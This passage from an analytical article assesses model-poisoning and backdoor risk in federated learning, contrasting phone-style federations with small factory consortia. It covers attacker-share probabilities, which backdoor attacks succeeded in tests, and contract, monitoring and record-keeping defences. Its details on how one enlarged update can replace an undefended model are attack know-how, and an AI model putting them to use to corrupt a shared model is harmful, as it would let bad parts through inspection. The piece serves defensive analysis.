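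Chen and colleagues extended the argument to backdoors. They object to four common assumptions: that attackers take part in every round, that they control 20 to 50 per cent of the clients, that they can see honest clients' updates, and that they can enlarge their own updates without anyone noticing the damage to accuracy. They illustrate the first two with a federation of 100 clients, from which the server draws ten at random each round. An attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99 per cent chance that at least four of the ten are malicious.

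The calculation treats the ten draws as independent, so the server could draw the same client twice. With 71 malicious clients, each draw picks one with a probability of 0.71, and the chance of picking three or fewer in ten draws is 0.9 per cent. With 70, it is 1.06 per cent, just too high. If the server draws ten different clients, as it normally would, 69 malicious clients are enough. Either way, an experiment that puts four attackers among the ten clients in every round corresponds to an attacker who controls most of the federation.

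However, many attacks need far fewer than four. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, at least one is among the ten chosen in 67 per cent of rounds, and a single enlarged update can replace the whole model if the server does not limit its size. Chen and colleagues also calculate that a client has only a 0.001 per cent chance of being chosen in five given rounds in a row (0.1⁵). This is correct for one particular client, but an attacker with ten clients does not need the same one each time. The chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of the ten is 0.67⁵, or about 13 per cent.

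Chen and colleagues tested backdoors in an ideal setting, where clients have similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections, and in a practical one, where all three vary and clients with poor connections are more likely to drop out of a round. Several backdoors worked almost perfectly on many datasets in the ideal setting. In the practical one, the results depended much more on the attack and the dataset.

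On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attack that uses rare examples stayed effective, while three others did poorly whatever the share of malicious clients. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but accuracy on ordinary records collapsed at that share, so the operator would have noticed. Several attacks still succeeded on everyday photographs, which resemble a factory's data more than shopping records do.

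The stated settings for the two cases differ only in the clients' data, devices and connections, so the comparison does not show how much random selection protects a federation, although Chen and colleagues name it as one of the causes. They also implemented untargeted attacks but did not report the results because they were incomplete. The server used plain FedAvg with no defence, so the experiments do not show how much protection a simple limit on update size would add.

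### Why the reassurance does not reach factories

Chen and colleagues study only cross-device federations, and their main arguments depend on that. Factories normally all take part in every round, so attackers do not have to wait for the server to choose a client they control. In a federation of five factories, two malicious ones supply 40 per cent of the updates in every round. The attacker in the calculation above must control about 70 of 100 devices to be nearly sure of supplying the same share.

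The next table compares one malicious factory with malicious devices. Both cases assume 200 rounds and equal weights, and the device case assumes that ten of 100 clients are drawn each round.

| | 1 bad device in 100 | 10 bad devices in 100 | 1 bad factory in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a malicious client, on average | 20 | 134 | 200 |
| Malicious share of all updates, on average | 1% | 10% | 25% |
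| Chance of a malicious client in each of five given rounds | 0.001% | 13% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues consider 1 to 10 per cent a realistic share of malicious clients. In a federation of nine or fewer, a single malicious client makes up at least 11 per cent. Chen and colleagues assume small shares partly because breaking into many devices is expensive. But in a small federation of factories, a dishonest factory does not have to break into anything, and an intruder needs to compromise only one plant.

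Factories also usually have suitable computers and stable connections, as in the experiments' ideal setting, but their data differ strongly from one factory to another. Backdoors might therefore work less well among factories than in the ideal setting, since differences in data may have caused most of the instability in the practical setting. But device failures and dropped connections, which help disrupt attacks on phones, would do little to protect a factory federation.

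Some of the objections apply to factories. A factory normally cannot see its partners' updates unless it runs the server, so Min-Max and similar attacks are harder to carry out than many papers suggest. Eight malicious companies out of 20, as in the PoiCGAN test, also seem unlikely in a federation based on contracts, unless one intruder reaches all eight through the same supplier. Laboratory tests therefore probably overstate how many factories would attack together, but not what one factory could do, because a single factory in a federation of four has more influence than most simulated attackers.

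### What protects factories instead

A factory federation protects itself mainly by knowing who its members are. Unlike a phone's owner, who can register under any name, a factory has an address, a management and a contract, so its partners can inspect it, exclude it, refuse to pay it or sue it.

Contracts deter a dishonest member only if the partners have a good chance of catching it. Let G be what the member gains from an attack, p the chance that the partners trace the attack to it, and L what it then loses in penalties and business. Cheating does not pay as long as

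p · L > G

If a supplier would gain 100,000 euros by getting a shared model to accept its scratched parts, and the partners would trace the attack half the time, a loss of more than 200,000 euros if caught is enough to deter it. If they would trace it only once in 20 times, the loss must exceed two million. Encrypting the updates lowers the chance of tracing an attack, while keeping each update and testing each new model by defect type raise it. A contract may therefore do very little to deter attacks if the partners don't keep such records.

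Contracts also do not stop an intruder who has taken over a member's computer, because the intruder is not bound by them. Contracts help more with accidental faults. The partners can agree in advance how to label each defect, how often to check cameras, and whom to tell when something breaks. An honest plant has no reason to hide a fault unless the contract punishes it for reporting one, so a sensible contract would penalise concealment more heavily than the fault itself.

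Chen and colleagues advise operators to monitor both the level of accuracy and how much it varies between rounds, because some attacks cause swings or reduce accuracy on ordinary data. This is easy in factories, where the same members take part in each round and operators don't have to allow for random selection. A sudden swing in the results for one defect type would be a reason to call the plants that see that defect most often.

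### What a clean record would prove

The accounts of the circuit-board and Comau trials mention no poisoning incident, but the trials were too short and involved too few partners to show much about how often factories will face one. If ten consortia each ran for a year without an incident, and all had the same yearly chance of one, that chance could still be as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate all ten would escape 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰). With 100 consortia and no incidents, the upper limit would be about 3 per cent.

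Such a calculation also assumes that the partners would notice an incident. With plain averaging, they might not, because a model that labels scratches as crazing looks like an undertrained one. A plant that finds the cause may not want to tell its customers that its inspection system passed bad parts. To find out how often bad updates occur, partners would have to keep every update, test every version of the model separately on each defect type, and record faults as well as attacks.
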